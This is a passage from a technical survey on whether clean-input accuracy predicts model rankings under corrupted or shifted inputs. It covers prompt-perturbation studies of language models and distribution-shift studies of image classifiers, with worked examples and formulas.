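It is surprisingly hard to tell whether more or less than half of them are. The dataset lists 3,949 clean photographs and 5,193 flawed ones, which makes 9,142, but only 7,147 photographs have flaw labels. At least 1,995 must therefore be in both groups. This can happen because five crowdworkers judged each photograph and a label needed only two votes, so the same picture could get two votes for "no flaws" and two for "blur". If these disputed pictures count as flawed, the corrupted share is 73%. If they count as clean, it is at most 45%. The crossover at 50% falls between the two.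 (The overall score doesn't settle the matter, because it also covers 1,753 photographs without flaw labels.)

But the reversal seems to come from the averaging. Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari describe the published figure as accuracy on all flawed photographs, but for each of the five models it equals, to within rounding, the unweighted average of the model's accuracies on the six types of flaw. In that average, the 169 obstructed photographs count as much as the 3,755 badly framed ones. ResNeXt-101 beats ConvNeXt-B by 3.0 to 6.2 points on the three rarest flaws and loses by 1.3 to 2.7 points on the three most common. The three rarest flaws account for less than 10% of the flaw labels but half of the weight in the average.

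Weighting each type of flaw by how often it occurs puts ConvNeXt-B ahead of ResNeXt-101 on flawed photographs, 49.6% to 48.3%, as well as on clean ones, so their ranking no longer reverses. This recalculation is approximate because it counts a photograph with two flaws twice. The gaps are also small, and the 1.2-point lead on clean photographs is only about 47 pictures. VOLO-d5 is well ahead of the other four models on clean photographs, and on flawed ones by either average, so the choice of average wouldn't matter to anyone choosing among these five for the app.

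## Language model rankings under typos, rewording and formatting changes

People misspell words, leave out small ones and paste stray line breaks into their prompts. By 2024, Sclar and colleagues had found that formatting alone could shift a language model's score, and Mizrahi and colleagues had found that rewording the instructions could reverse rankings. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* that most benchmarks still assume clean input.

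### Checking that the answer stays the same

*Brittlebench* sorts prompt changes that don't affect the correct answer into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, missing small words, extra spaces, and words split in two or run together. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Additions give the model a persona, an emotional appeal or an explanatory restatement. In the last group, another model, GPT-4o, paraphrases the prompt.

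Damaged text needs more checking than a blurred photograph, because losing one word can change a question's meaning. *Brittlebench* used GPT-5 to check 2,400 questions with the word-level changes most likely to do harm, and GPT-5 flagged only five as having lost information needed for the answer. One kind of failure came from breaking up a phrase such as "greater than". Three expert annotators judged a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time.

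*perturber* (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 text alterations in 11 families and uses a language model to judge whether the altered text keeps its meaning. The model judged that all the padding and formatting changes did, but only 74% of the word-level ones. The test used only six input texts, and the judge was sometimes lenient. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France".

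In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to replace words with synonyms, and they describe no check by human readers. In one of their examples, the correct option in a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow changes from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". A well-informed person could probably still guess it, but the option no longer gives the theory's name. Some of the accuracy that models lose on such questions may therefore come from damage to the questions rather than from the models' sensitivity to wording.

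### What the 63% figure measures

*Brittlebench* covers six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science). It tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models were three Llama and three Qwen models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters. *Brittlebench* ranked these six on each benchmark before and after each alteration, and used Spearman's ρ to measure how well the two rankings agreed. It did this first with no worked examples in the prompt and then with a few.

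| Alteration | Mean ρ, no worked examples | Mean ρ, a few worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Free paraphrase | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Split words | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Typos | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Persona | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Line breaks at both ends | 0.63 | 0.74 |

A single alteration changed the order of the six models in 63% of cases. Six models form 15 pairs, and a reversal in any pair counts as a change. Tran restates the result as a reversal between two models in 63% of cases, which is a much stronger claim than the one the researchers measured.

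The published correlations limit how many pairs of models could have reversed order. With six models, each reversed pair lowers ρ by at least 0.057. The correlations for all 15 alterations, with and without worked examples, average 0.86, so on average at most about 2.5 of the 15 model pairs (16%) reversed.

The order is even steadier when models are ranked by their average accuracy over the six benchmarks. Without worked examples, nine of the 15 alterations leave the order unchanged and the other six reverse one pair each, for a total of six reversals in 225 comparisons. Typos lower the accuracy of every one of these models by 7 to 9 points but reverse no pairs. Four of the six reversals involve the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which were only 1.7 points apart on clean prompts.

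The two smaller Qwen models show the largest reversal. The 8-billion-parameter model leads the 4-billion one by 78.5% to 75.7% on clean prompts, but trails it by 62.0% to 68.5% when quotation marks surround the prompt. They tie when 30% of prompts have the surrounding quotation marks.

### Item difficulty and prompt sensitivity

*Brittlebench* also measures how often a model's answer to the same question changes between being right and wrong. Let *Y* be 1 if the model answers question *D* correctly under alteration *P*, and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of *Y* splits into two parts:

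$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]$$

The first part, the variance between questions, is large when some questions are consistently harder than others. The second part, the variance within questions, is large when a model answers the same question correctly in one form and incorrectly in another. In an invented example, a model answers one question correctly in all four of its versions and another in only two of four. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the difference between the questions. The other 0.125, or two thirds of the total, comes from prompt sensitivity, because the result on the second question changes between versions.

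Prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial models. These shares depend on which alterations the researchers chose, since harsher ones would raise them. The researchers treat the share due to prompt sensitivity as an upper bound because they ran each model only once per condition, so a model that sometimes gives different answers to an identical prompt would look sensitive to the alteration.

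A ranking can be stable even when prompt sensitivity accounts for a large share of the variance. It accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU, yet MMLU has the steadiest ranking in the study by Kostić and colleagues. Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out, or answers can change about equally often for every model. The changes cancelled out in Tran's study when swapping commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there", changed around fifty answers per model but barely changed any model's average accuracy.

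### Commercial models and harder tasks

Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to typos and GPT-5 lost 9.3. Averaged over the six benchmarks, Claude led GPT-5 on clean prompts and under all 15 alterations, so no mix of clean and altered prompts would put GPT-5 ahead. But *Brittlebench* used GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which isn't how one would run it on hard questions, and newer models have since replaced both. In a separate test, asking Claude to reason step by step reduced its average loss only slightly, from 2.79 points to 2.38.

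The open-weight, 32-billion-parameter Qwen model led Claude by 2.9 points on clean prompts but trailed it by 0.4 points on prompts with typos. By default, the typo program gives each word a 50% chance of being altered. Claude would rank above Qwen only if at least about 89% of prompts had typos that severe.

The largest reversal in the study comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that a model answers in its own words. Qwen-32B leads Llama-3.3-70B by 65.1% to 53.8% on clean problems. Padding cuts Qwen's score to 20.5% but Llama's only to 49.2%, so they tie when 28% of prompts have padding, and Llama leads above that. The researchers attribute Qwen's drop to unstable reasoning, though some of it might come from correct answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read.

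On HumanEval, a programming test, word-level changes reduced both models' accuracy from more than 37% to less than 2%. The models often copied broken words from the prompt into their programs, which then wouldn't run. This is a real failure, although copying names exactly is usually correct in programming.

### Why the MMLU order barely moves

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on MMLU and two tasks that are harder to score, SQuAD and AMEGA. They used 1,000 questions from SQuAD, the reading test in Kovatchev and Lease's study. AMEGA has 135 open questions about clinical cases, and a language model grades the answers against medical guidelines. The researchers substituted synonyms and also rearranged sentences, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. The 23 models form 253 pairs, so Kendall's τ can be converted into an approximate number of pairs whose order reversed.

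| Benchmark | Synonyms: τ | Reversed pairs | Sentence structure: τ | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 | 3 | 0.99 | 1 |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 9 | 0.87 | 16 |
| AMEGA | 0.89 | 14 | 0.87 | 16 |

These rankings look far more stable than the 63% figure suggests, but much of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. In each of the six comparisons, at least one pair of models switched order, so by the yes-or-no measure in *Brittlebench* the ranking changed in 100% of cases. The more models a study ranks, the more likely it is that some pair will switch.

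A large fall in accuracy also doesn't necessarily change the rankings. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the 23 models' MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, far more than changing sentence structure did on any benchmark. But 18 of the models lost similar amounts (7.6 to 10.2 points), so they mostly kept their ranks. The other five were small. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest, scored 13% on clean questions, which is below chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. Such low starting scores probably explain part of the strong correlation (0.84) that Kostić and colleagues found between a model's size and its loss on MMLU. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

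Models change places more easily when their clean scores are close together. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD when synonyms replaced some of the words. Those positions match the ranking by semantic answer similarity, which gives partial credit for answers close in meaning to the correct one. On that score, the four models that overtook it had been 0.1 to 0.4 points behind and ended up 0.1 to 0.5 points ahead. Twelve of the 23 models had clean scores between 92.0 and 94.4, so a small change could move a model several places. On AMEGA, which is scored out of 50, 13 of the 23 models were within four points of each other. The MMLU scores ranged from 13% to 86%, with fewer near-ties.

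The effect of chance is harder to separate from the effect of close scores, because the benchmarks with close scores also have fewer questions. Kostić and colleagues used roughly 16 times as many questions for MMLU as for SQuAD, so random error on MMLU is about a quarter as large.

The effect on rankings also depends on the type of alteration. Kostić and colleagues tested only rewording, but in *Brittlebench* padding changed the order of the models most. No paraphrase there lowered any open-weight model's average by more than 1.2 points when the prompt had no worked examples. One possible reason for the larger losses that Kostić and colleagues found on MMLU is that they replaced words in the answer options as well as in the questions, as the Maslow example shows.

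### The same typos on two benchmarks

*LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tested 12 small and medium-sized open-weight models on questions with typos in 10%, 30% or 50% of the words. It also altered answer options and instructions, but some of those alterations change the correct answer, so only the typo tests are relevant here. The models and the kind of typo are the same for MMLU and GPQA, so the published scores on the two can be compared. The values of τ below come from counting the reversed pairs of models in those scores.

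| Words with typos | MMLU: average fall (points) | MMLU: τ | GPQA: average fall (points) | GPQA: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.97 | 0.7 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 0.94 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.70 |

On MMLU, more typos lower accuracy further and cause more reversals in the ranking, as one would expect if some models handle typos better than others. On GPQA, the mildest typos change the ranking almost as much as the heaviest, and average accuracy hardly changes. These ranking changes look like chance, because there was little real difference between most of the models. Eleven of the 12 got between 24% and 34% of the clean GPQA questions right, and guessing among the four options would get 25%.

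Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 34.4% on the original GPQA questions in one of the paper's two sets of results and 31.9% in the other. This 2.5-point difference, which occurs without any typos, is more than three times the average effect of the typos.

Chance probably contributes to the 63% figure as well, since GPQA is also one of the six benchmarks in *Brittlebench*. Researchers could estimate the effect of chance by comparing rankings from random halves of the same clean benchmark, much as Kovatchev and Lease compared their slices with random subsets.

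A faulty clean score can also make rankings appear to reverse. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options, Gemma-2-2B-it scored 9.4% on clean questions and 28.9% with typos in a tenth of the words. Typos are very unlikely to triple a model's accuracy, and 9.4% is about what guessing would achieve, though Kodavali and Singh describe this model and its base version as robust. Both models stayed near their low clean scores in most of the tests with altered answer options, so the typo tests may have used different settings. All four pairs that reverse on MMLU-Pro at this level of typos involve one of these two models, so if their clean scores are wrong, none of the reversals is real.

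### How common such errors are in real prompts

These studies mostly compare model rankings when every prompt is clean with rankings when every prompt is altered, which correspond to corrupted shares of 0 and 1 in the crossover formula. This shows which pairs of models reverse order, but someone choosing a model also needs to know whether the crossover falls above or below the share of altered prompts in actual use.

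In Kodavali and Singh's MMLU tests, Phi-3.5-mini leads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 0.63 points on clean questions, but Llama leads at every level of typos.

| Words with typos in an altered question | Phi-3.5-mini (%) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (%) | Crossover share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 68.65 | 68.02 | – |
| 10% | 65.89 | 66.22 | 66% |
| 30% | 61.99 | 63.41 | 31% |
| 50% | 58.05 | 60.89 | 18% |

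Llama is the better choice if more than 18% of questions have typos in half their words, or if more than 66% have typos in a tenth of their words. The 66% figure is very uncertain. Phi's lead on clean questions is about 90 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions. When Kodavali and Singh regenerated the altered questions with different random seeds, MMLU scores typically varied by 0.5 to 1 point, so Llama's 0.33-point lead under mild typos could easily disappear.

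The available data suggest that the share of real prompts with typos is lower than either of these. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of people using a language model through WhatsApp, found spelling errors in 9% of the questions that users wrote freely. At that share, Phi would still lead by 0.54 points if the misspelled questions had typos in a tenth of their words, and by 0.32 points if they had typos in half. For two models to swap ranks at 9%, the one that does better on misspelled prompts must lead on them by about ten times as much as it trails on clean ones. This condition is hard to meet with typos because they tend to hurt all models by similar amounts.

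This 9% comes from a single service, and users elsewhere may type more or less carefully. A question with one misspelled word also counts the same as a question full of them, so the figure doesn't measure how severe the errors are. Missing punctuation and odd spacing don't count as spelling errors. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) uses a grammar checker to count errors in real users' messages, and an operator could apply the same method to a sample of its own prompts. Liu and colleagues imitate typos using the layout of each language's keyboard, which is more realistic than changing letters at random.

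The share of real prompts with padding or other formatting changes may be close to either 0 or 1. Few people type five quotation marks before a question, but a company's software might wrap every prompt in the same quotation marks or line breaks. That company doesn't need to estimate a mixture because it can test the candidate models with its exact template.

The same freedom to choose a template can distort public leaderboards. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. These models often take a short instruction along with the text, and contributors to the leaderboard can choose their own. Giving one model its best instruction while the others kept their default ones changed its rank.

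## When clean accuracy predicts accuracy on corrupted inputs

Clean benchmark scores are easy to find, but measuring corrupted accuracy usually takes extra testing. If the models rank in the same order on clean and corrupted inputs, every mix of the two gives that ranking, and the extra testing wouldn't change it. Some mixes will give a different ranking if even one pair of models switches order on corrupted inputs.

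The condition concerns only the order of the models, not how much accuracy they lose. Three models that score 95%, 90% and 85% on clean inputs could drop to 40%, 31% and 30% on corrupted ones and still keep their ranks, whatever share of the test inputs is corrupted. Whether the condition holds depends on which corruptions the test includes.

### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 with standard training, 86 with a technique meant to increase robustness, and 30 trained on much more data than usual. For each new set of photographs, they plotted the standard models' accuracy on that set against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They rescaled both axes to spread out accuracies near 0% and 100%, then fitted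 a line.

The fit was nearly perfect for ImageNet-V2, with an *R*² (the fraction of the variation in one accuracy explained by a linear fit to the other) of 1.00. *R*² was 0.95 for ObjectNet and for one set of video frames, and 0.83 for another set whose categories match ImageNet's less well.

If β(*c*) is the accuracy that the line predicts for a model with clean accuracy *c*, the model's *effective robustness* is its distance above the line:

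$$\text{ER}(f) = r_f - \beta(c_f)$$

Here $r_f$ is accuracy on the shifted inputs, which may be corrupted or newly collected. Taori and colleagues introduced the measure because a model's higher accuracy on shifted inputs may only reflect higher accuracy in general.

Like the relative mCE, effective robustness can't rank models by itself, though it does help explain reversals. Suppose A has the higher clean accuracy. Then B's lead on shifted inputs is

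$$r_B - r_A = \big[\text{ER}(B)-\text{ER}(A)\big] - \big[\beta(c_A)-\beta(c_B)\big]$$

B overtakes A on shifted inputs only if its advantage in effective robustness is larger than the lead that the line predicts for A.

Few of the accurate models were far above the line. On ImageNet-V2 and the other newly collected sets, the main exceptions were models with much more training data. The largest effective robustness Taori and colleagues list for these models is 2.1 points, for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000. But more data didn't always help. One network trained on 300 million extra images was 1.1 points above the line, and another trained on the same images was 0.23 points below it.

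A model can also be well above the line and still be a poor choice. In a test that scored each model on its worst frame from a short stretch of video, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But their accuracy on those frames averaged 8.5 points lower than that of comparable networks without adversarial training. They were above the line mainly because their clean accuracy was so low that the line predicted very low accuracy on those frames.

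Taori and colleagues also found that robustness to artificial damage at most weakly predicted robustness on new photographs, which agrees with the VizWiz-Classification results.

### Linear trends across thousands of models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in more kinds of data, using more than 3,000 models. These ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image, to large neural networks. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on the first, tested them on held-out data from both, and fitted a line to the two sets of accuracies.

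| Training data | Shifted test | Models | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs collected in the same way) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (photographs from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C, brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
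| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam), pretrained models | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam), models trained from scratch | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The lines are straight on a *probit* scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2). The conversion keeps accuracies in the same order, so it doesn't affect which models swap places in the rankings.

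Miller and colleagues explain how such a line can arise with an artificial task. Inputs belong to one of two classes and have *d* features. The features follow bell curves centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other, with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier adds up the features with weights θ, and its clean accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}\right)$$

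where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. Now let a distribution shift multiply μ by *a* and σ by *g*, and also move the class centres in a random direction. If there are thousands of features, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to θ, so that movement barely affects the classifier. This leaves

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) \approx \frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{clean accuracy})$$

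The ratio *a*/*g* is the same for every linear classifier, so they all fall on one line. If *a* is 0.7 and *g* is 1, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy drops to about 87.5%, and one with 90% drops to about 81.5%. The derivation assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier and that the variation grows by the same factor in every direction. The first assumption fails if an adversary who knows θ chooses the direction, and it could fail if pretraining data contains information about the shift. If either assumption fails, the classifiers may no longer fall on one line.

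### A close fit can leave the top of the ranking unsettled

Even with an *R*² of 0.99, clean accuracy may not predict how similar models rank on shifted inputs, because *R*² depends on how widely the models' clean accuracies vary. As an invented example, suppose shifted accuracy rises one for one with clean accuracy and models typically deviate from the line by 1 point. If the models' clean accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, *R*² is 400/401, or 0.998. Among leading models whose clean accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, the same deviations give an *R*² of 0.5.

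A few very weak models can produce a high *R*² almost by themselves. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with scores meant to estimate models' accuracy on new data. The *R*² between the scores and the true accuracies was 0.912, but Spearman's ρ between the two rankings was only 0.475. *R*² can also be high when the fitted line slopes downwards.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect in a real ranking. Li, Wang and colleagues tested 706 adversarially trained models. For those trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked ordinary images and accuracy on attacked images that were also corrupted or newly collected had an *R*² of 0.99. But among the ten models with the highest accuracy on attacked ordinary images, which were within about six points of one another, seven of the 45 pairs reversed order on the shifted images (Kendall's τ = 0.69).

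When tested without attacks, however, the same ten models rank in the same order on the shifted images as on the clean ones, where their accuracies range from 88.5% to 95.2%. Ranking them by clean accuracy would therefore have given the correct order for any mixture of clean images and that set of shifted ones.

The probability of a reversal depends on the clean gap, the size of the deviations and the corrupted share. In an invented example, corrupted accuracy again rises one for one with clean accuracy, and each model has an independent, normally distributed deviation with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two such deviations has a standard deviation of √2. If A's clean lead is *g* points, the probability that B scores higher at a corrupted share α is

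$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\alpha\sqrt2}\right)$$

| Clean gap (points) | 10% corrupted | 25% corrupted | 50% corrupted | All corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 7.9% | 24% | 36% |
| 1 | Almost 0 | 0.2% | 7.9% | 24% |
| 2 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.2% | 7.9% |
| 5 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.02% |

Two models half a point apart on clean inputs have a 36% chance of switching order if all the inputs are corrupted, but only about a 0.02% chance if a tenth are. Models five points apart almost never switch, even if every input is corrupted. If five models were spaced half a point apart, an average of 2.5 of their ten pairs would switch order on corrupted inputs, giving an average τ of about 0.5. These five could belong to a much larger group in which the *R*² between clean and corrupted accuracy is above 0.99.

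Real deviations can be larger than 1 point. A line fitted to the seven networks in the earlier ImageNet-C table has a slope of 0.92 and an *R*² of 0.86, and the typical deviation from it is about 3 points. With deviations of that size, two networks whose clean accuracy differs by 2.6 points would switch order on corrupted images about 30% of the time. VGG-19 and ResNet-18 differ by that much, and their order does reverse. The calculation also assumes that deviations are unrelated. Two versions of the same network probably deviate in similar ways, which makes their order less likely to reverse.

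A shallower slope also makes a reversal more likely. For accuracy under attack on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found a slope of only about 0.1 under artificial fog, so a 10-point gain without fog predicted a 1-point gain with it. At that slope, a five-point lead shrinks to half a point, and the chance of a reversal on foggy images, again with deviations of 1 point, is back to 36%.

### How often the pattern holds

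Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested the pattern on a wider range of tasks. They took networks of nine designs, already trained on ImageNet, and trained them further on new tasks, producing more than 31,000 networks. From 36 datasets they made 172 pairs, such as clip art and sketches, each combining a training dataset with a shifted test dataset that had the same classes.

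The pairs followed four patterns:

- In some, shifted accuracy rose steadily with in-distribution accuracy.
- In others, nearly all the networks did very well on the in-distribution test but had widely varying shifted accuracy.
- Sometimes every network failed on the shifted data, however well it did on the original data.
- The remaining pairs had no clear relationship at all.

Wenzel and colleagues never saw a downward trend between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data. They also measured which scores best predicted a network's error on shifted data, averaging rank correlations over the tasks. In-distribution error was the best predictor that required only in-distribution data. Error on artificially corrupted images also correlated strongly with error on shifted data, but it added little once they accounted for in-distribution error. Error on a different shifted dataset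 was a better predictor than any of these.

That finding is about natural shifts, such as photographs from new places. Their results suggest that clean accuracy predicts accuracy under artificial corruption even better. When they looked for common factors behind all the scores, clean and corrupted error depended mostly on the same factor, while error under natural shifts also depended on an additional one.

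Network rankings are much more consistent when errors are averaged over many datasets than on individual dataset pairs. Average errors for the nine designs ranged from 10.1% to 14.5% in-distribution and from 36.4% to 44.3% on shifted data, and no two designs swapped order between the two averages. But Wenzel and colleagues describe the order of the networks as largely random from one dataset pair to another, at least where in-distribution scores were all close to perfect. Someone choosing a general-purpose network could therefore rely on clean accuracy more than someone choosing a network for a single, unusual kind of image.

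### Where noise breaks the trend

Clean accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on some of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. When Miller and colleagues added Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction, the fit between clean and noisy accuracy had an *R*² of only 0.44. *R*² rose to 0.93 when they used noise whose variation across directions matched that of CIFAR-10 images.

In an invented example, classifier A relies on a feature centred on 1.6 for one class and −1.6 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Classifier B relies on a feature on a tenth of that scale, centred on 0.16 and −0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both are right 94.5% of the time. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 affects both features, A still gets 93.7% right, but B gets only 69.4%. If the noise is instead proportional to each feature's standard deviation (0.3 for A and 0.03 for B), both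 get 93.7%. Clean accuracy doesn't show the scale of the feature a model relies on, so it can't predict how much accuracy the model will lose when noise of the same size affects every feature.

Adversarial training makes networks more alike in this respect. Li and colleagues compared fits for their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with fits for standard networks, which they copied from Miller and colleagues:

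| Corruption | *R*², standard training | *R*², adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| Shot noise | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Glass blur | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Impulse noise | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Pixelation | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| JPEG compression | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Defocus blur | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Contrast | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The comparison isn't exact, because Miller and colleagues rescaled the accuracies before fitting and Li and colleagues didn't. The value of 0.00 for Gaussian noise is far below the 0.44 in the other experiment, perhaps because the amount of noise or the set of networks differed. But in both experiments, clean accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy under Gaussian noise. Miller and colleagues found more linear trends on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption, and they don't know why.

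### Tissue slides and near-duplicate photographs

Camelyon17 consists of small image patches of lymph node tissue, and a model has to decide whether each patch contains a tumour. The shifted test patches come from a hospital that contributed no training images and stains and scans tissue in its own way. Miller and colleagues found that models with about 95% accuracy on patches from the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The *R*² between the two accuracies was 0.40. Averaging ten runs of each model gave 0.39, so chance differences between training runs weren't the main cause of the low *R*².

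Training with random colour changes, designed to imitate the differences between hospitals, raised *R*² to 0.77, or 0.95 when averaged over ten runs. It also raised accuracy at the new hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't help; *R*² was only 0.05. However, all the models trained with colour changes were fairly accurate on the original hospitals, and weaker ones might not have followed the same line.

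Another possible cause is the small number of slides. The new hospital's tens of thousands of patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide resemble each other. To test the effect of having few sources, Miller and colleagues made test sets of 10,000 images by repeatedly altering a smaller set of original CIFAR photographs. The linear fit was very poor with only one or two originals per class and much better with a hundred or more. A large test set made from a few sources can therefore produce reversals that wouldn't appear in a more varied one.

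Clean accuracy can also be a poor predictor because the clean test is flawed. Wildlife cameras take photographs in bursts, and an early version of iWildCam assigned each photograph at random to training or testing, so some test images were almost identical to training images. Pretrained models all scored highly on this test, but their accuracy on new cameras varied widely. Splitting the photographs by date reduced the overlap and made the clean score a much better predictor of accuracy on new cameras.

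### When better clean accuracy goes with worse shifted accuracy

A negative correlation would be more misleading than a weak one, because models that ranked higher on clean inputs would tend to rank lower on corrupted ones. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced negative correlations by combining wrong training labels with features that don't determine the correct answer. In one experiment, they trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a clue to the label, and they added label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among the networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted images. The correlation was positive when the training labels were correct, and positive but weaker for networks that hadn't memorised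 all the noisy labels.

Their theorem concerns a linear classifier that adds up weighted features and chooses a class by the sign of the total. A few *signal* features determine the correct answer, and the rest are *nuisance* features. The shift changes only the nuisance features, each independently, with random variation of size σ. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Every nuisance feature that the classifier uses has a weight of at least $w_{\min}$ and at most $w_{\max}$ in size.
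2. On average, the shift pushes the total towards the wrong class. The strength of this push, per unit of weight on the nuisance features, is at least γ.
3. The classifier's totals on unshifted inputs are small enough for the push to overcome them. If it uses *K* nuisance features and its largest total is *C*, then *C* is at most $K w_{\min}\gamma$.

Under these conditions, the shift makes the classifier wrong about an input that it had correctly put in the positive class with a probability of at least

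$$1-e^{-\Gamma},\qquad \Gamma=\frac{K\,(w_{\min}\gamma-C/K)^2}{2\sigma^2 w_{\max}^2}$$

In an invented example with 100 nuisance features, weights of 0.1, a push of 0.3, σ = 1 and a largest total of 1, the average push changes the total by −3. This is more than enough to make the total negative, and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 86%. With 200 nuisance features, the guarantee rises above 99%. With 30, the average push changes the total by only −0.9, so the third condition fails and the theorem guarantees nothing.

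A classifier that memorises label noise has to use nuisance features, because the signal features can't predict labels that are wrong at random. In simulations by Sanyal and colleagues, more training data improved in-distribution accuracy but also added more wrong labels to memorise, so the classifier used more nuisance features and was less accurate after the shift.

Label noise may not reverse rankings on every corrupted test. The second condition requires a shift in a consistent direction, but noise that is equally likely to raise or lower each feature produces an average shift of zero. In the simulations, the correlation gradually became positive again as the shift turned away from the direction that harmed the classifier most. The label noise in the satellite experiment was also extreme.

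### Shortcuts and the benchmarks that leave them out

A *shortcut* (or spurious feature) predicts the answer in the training data but isn't part of what makes the answer correct. If most photographs of cows show grass, a model can do well by recognising grass. Suppose model A relies on a shortcut that is right 95% of the time, and model B recognises the object itself and is right 90% of the time (these numbers are invented). On test inputs where the shortcut is wrong 95% of the time, A scores 5% and B still scores 90%, so B ranks first once these inputs make up more than 5.6% of the test.

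*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial shortcuts to clinical data. It found that when a shortcut was strong enough, models with standard training relied on it completely and did worse than chance on test data where the shortcut was reversed.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report negative correlations in several real datasets too, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. The usual score was also misleading in the label-error study by Northcutt and colleagues, where networks that matched the original labels better tended to do worse on the corrected ones.

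These results seem to conflict with those of Wenzel and colleagues, who saw no downward trend in 172 pairs. The choice of models may explain the difference. Teney and colleagues point out that researchers who select models by in-distribution accuracy may never see the ones that do best on shifted data. Wenzel and colleagues searched many training settings and kept four combinations, including those that gave the best results for each design. This could have excluded less accurate networks that would have coped better with a shift, though their study doesn't show whether it did.

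The choice of datasets also matters. *Spawrious* (2023) argues that many benchmarks for distribution shift don't deliberately build in shortcuts that reverse at test time. For example, the standard satellite-image benchmark tests models on photographs taken several years after the training images, but it doesn't reverse the link between regions and labels. A model that relies on the region may therefore do well on both the original and the later photographs. The absence of negative correlations in such benchmarks is good evidence about the shifts they contain, but not about reversed shortcuts.

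### Models with different training data

A leaderboard may include models that follow different lines. On iWildCam, Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife photographs. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, pretrained models stayed on the usual line after further training on the task. But ImageNet models used without any CIFAR-10 training were above the CIFAR-10 line. They had not been trained on either dataset, so there was less reason to expect higher accuracy on one than on the other.

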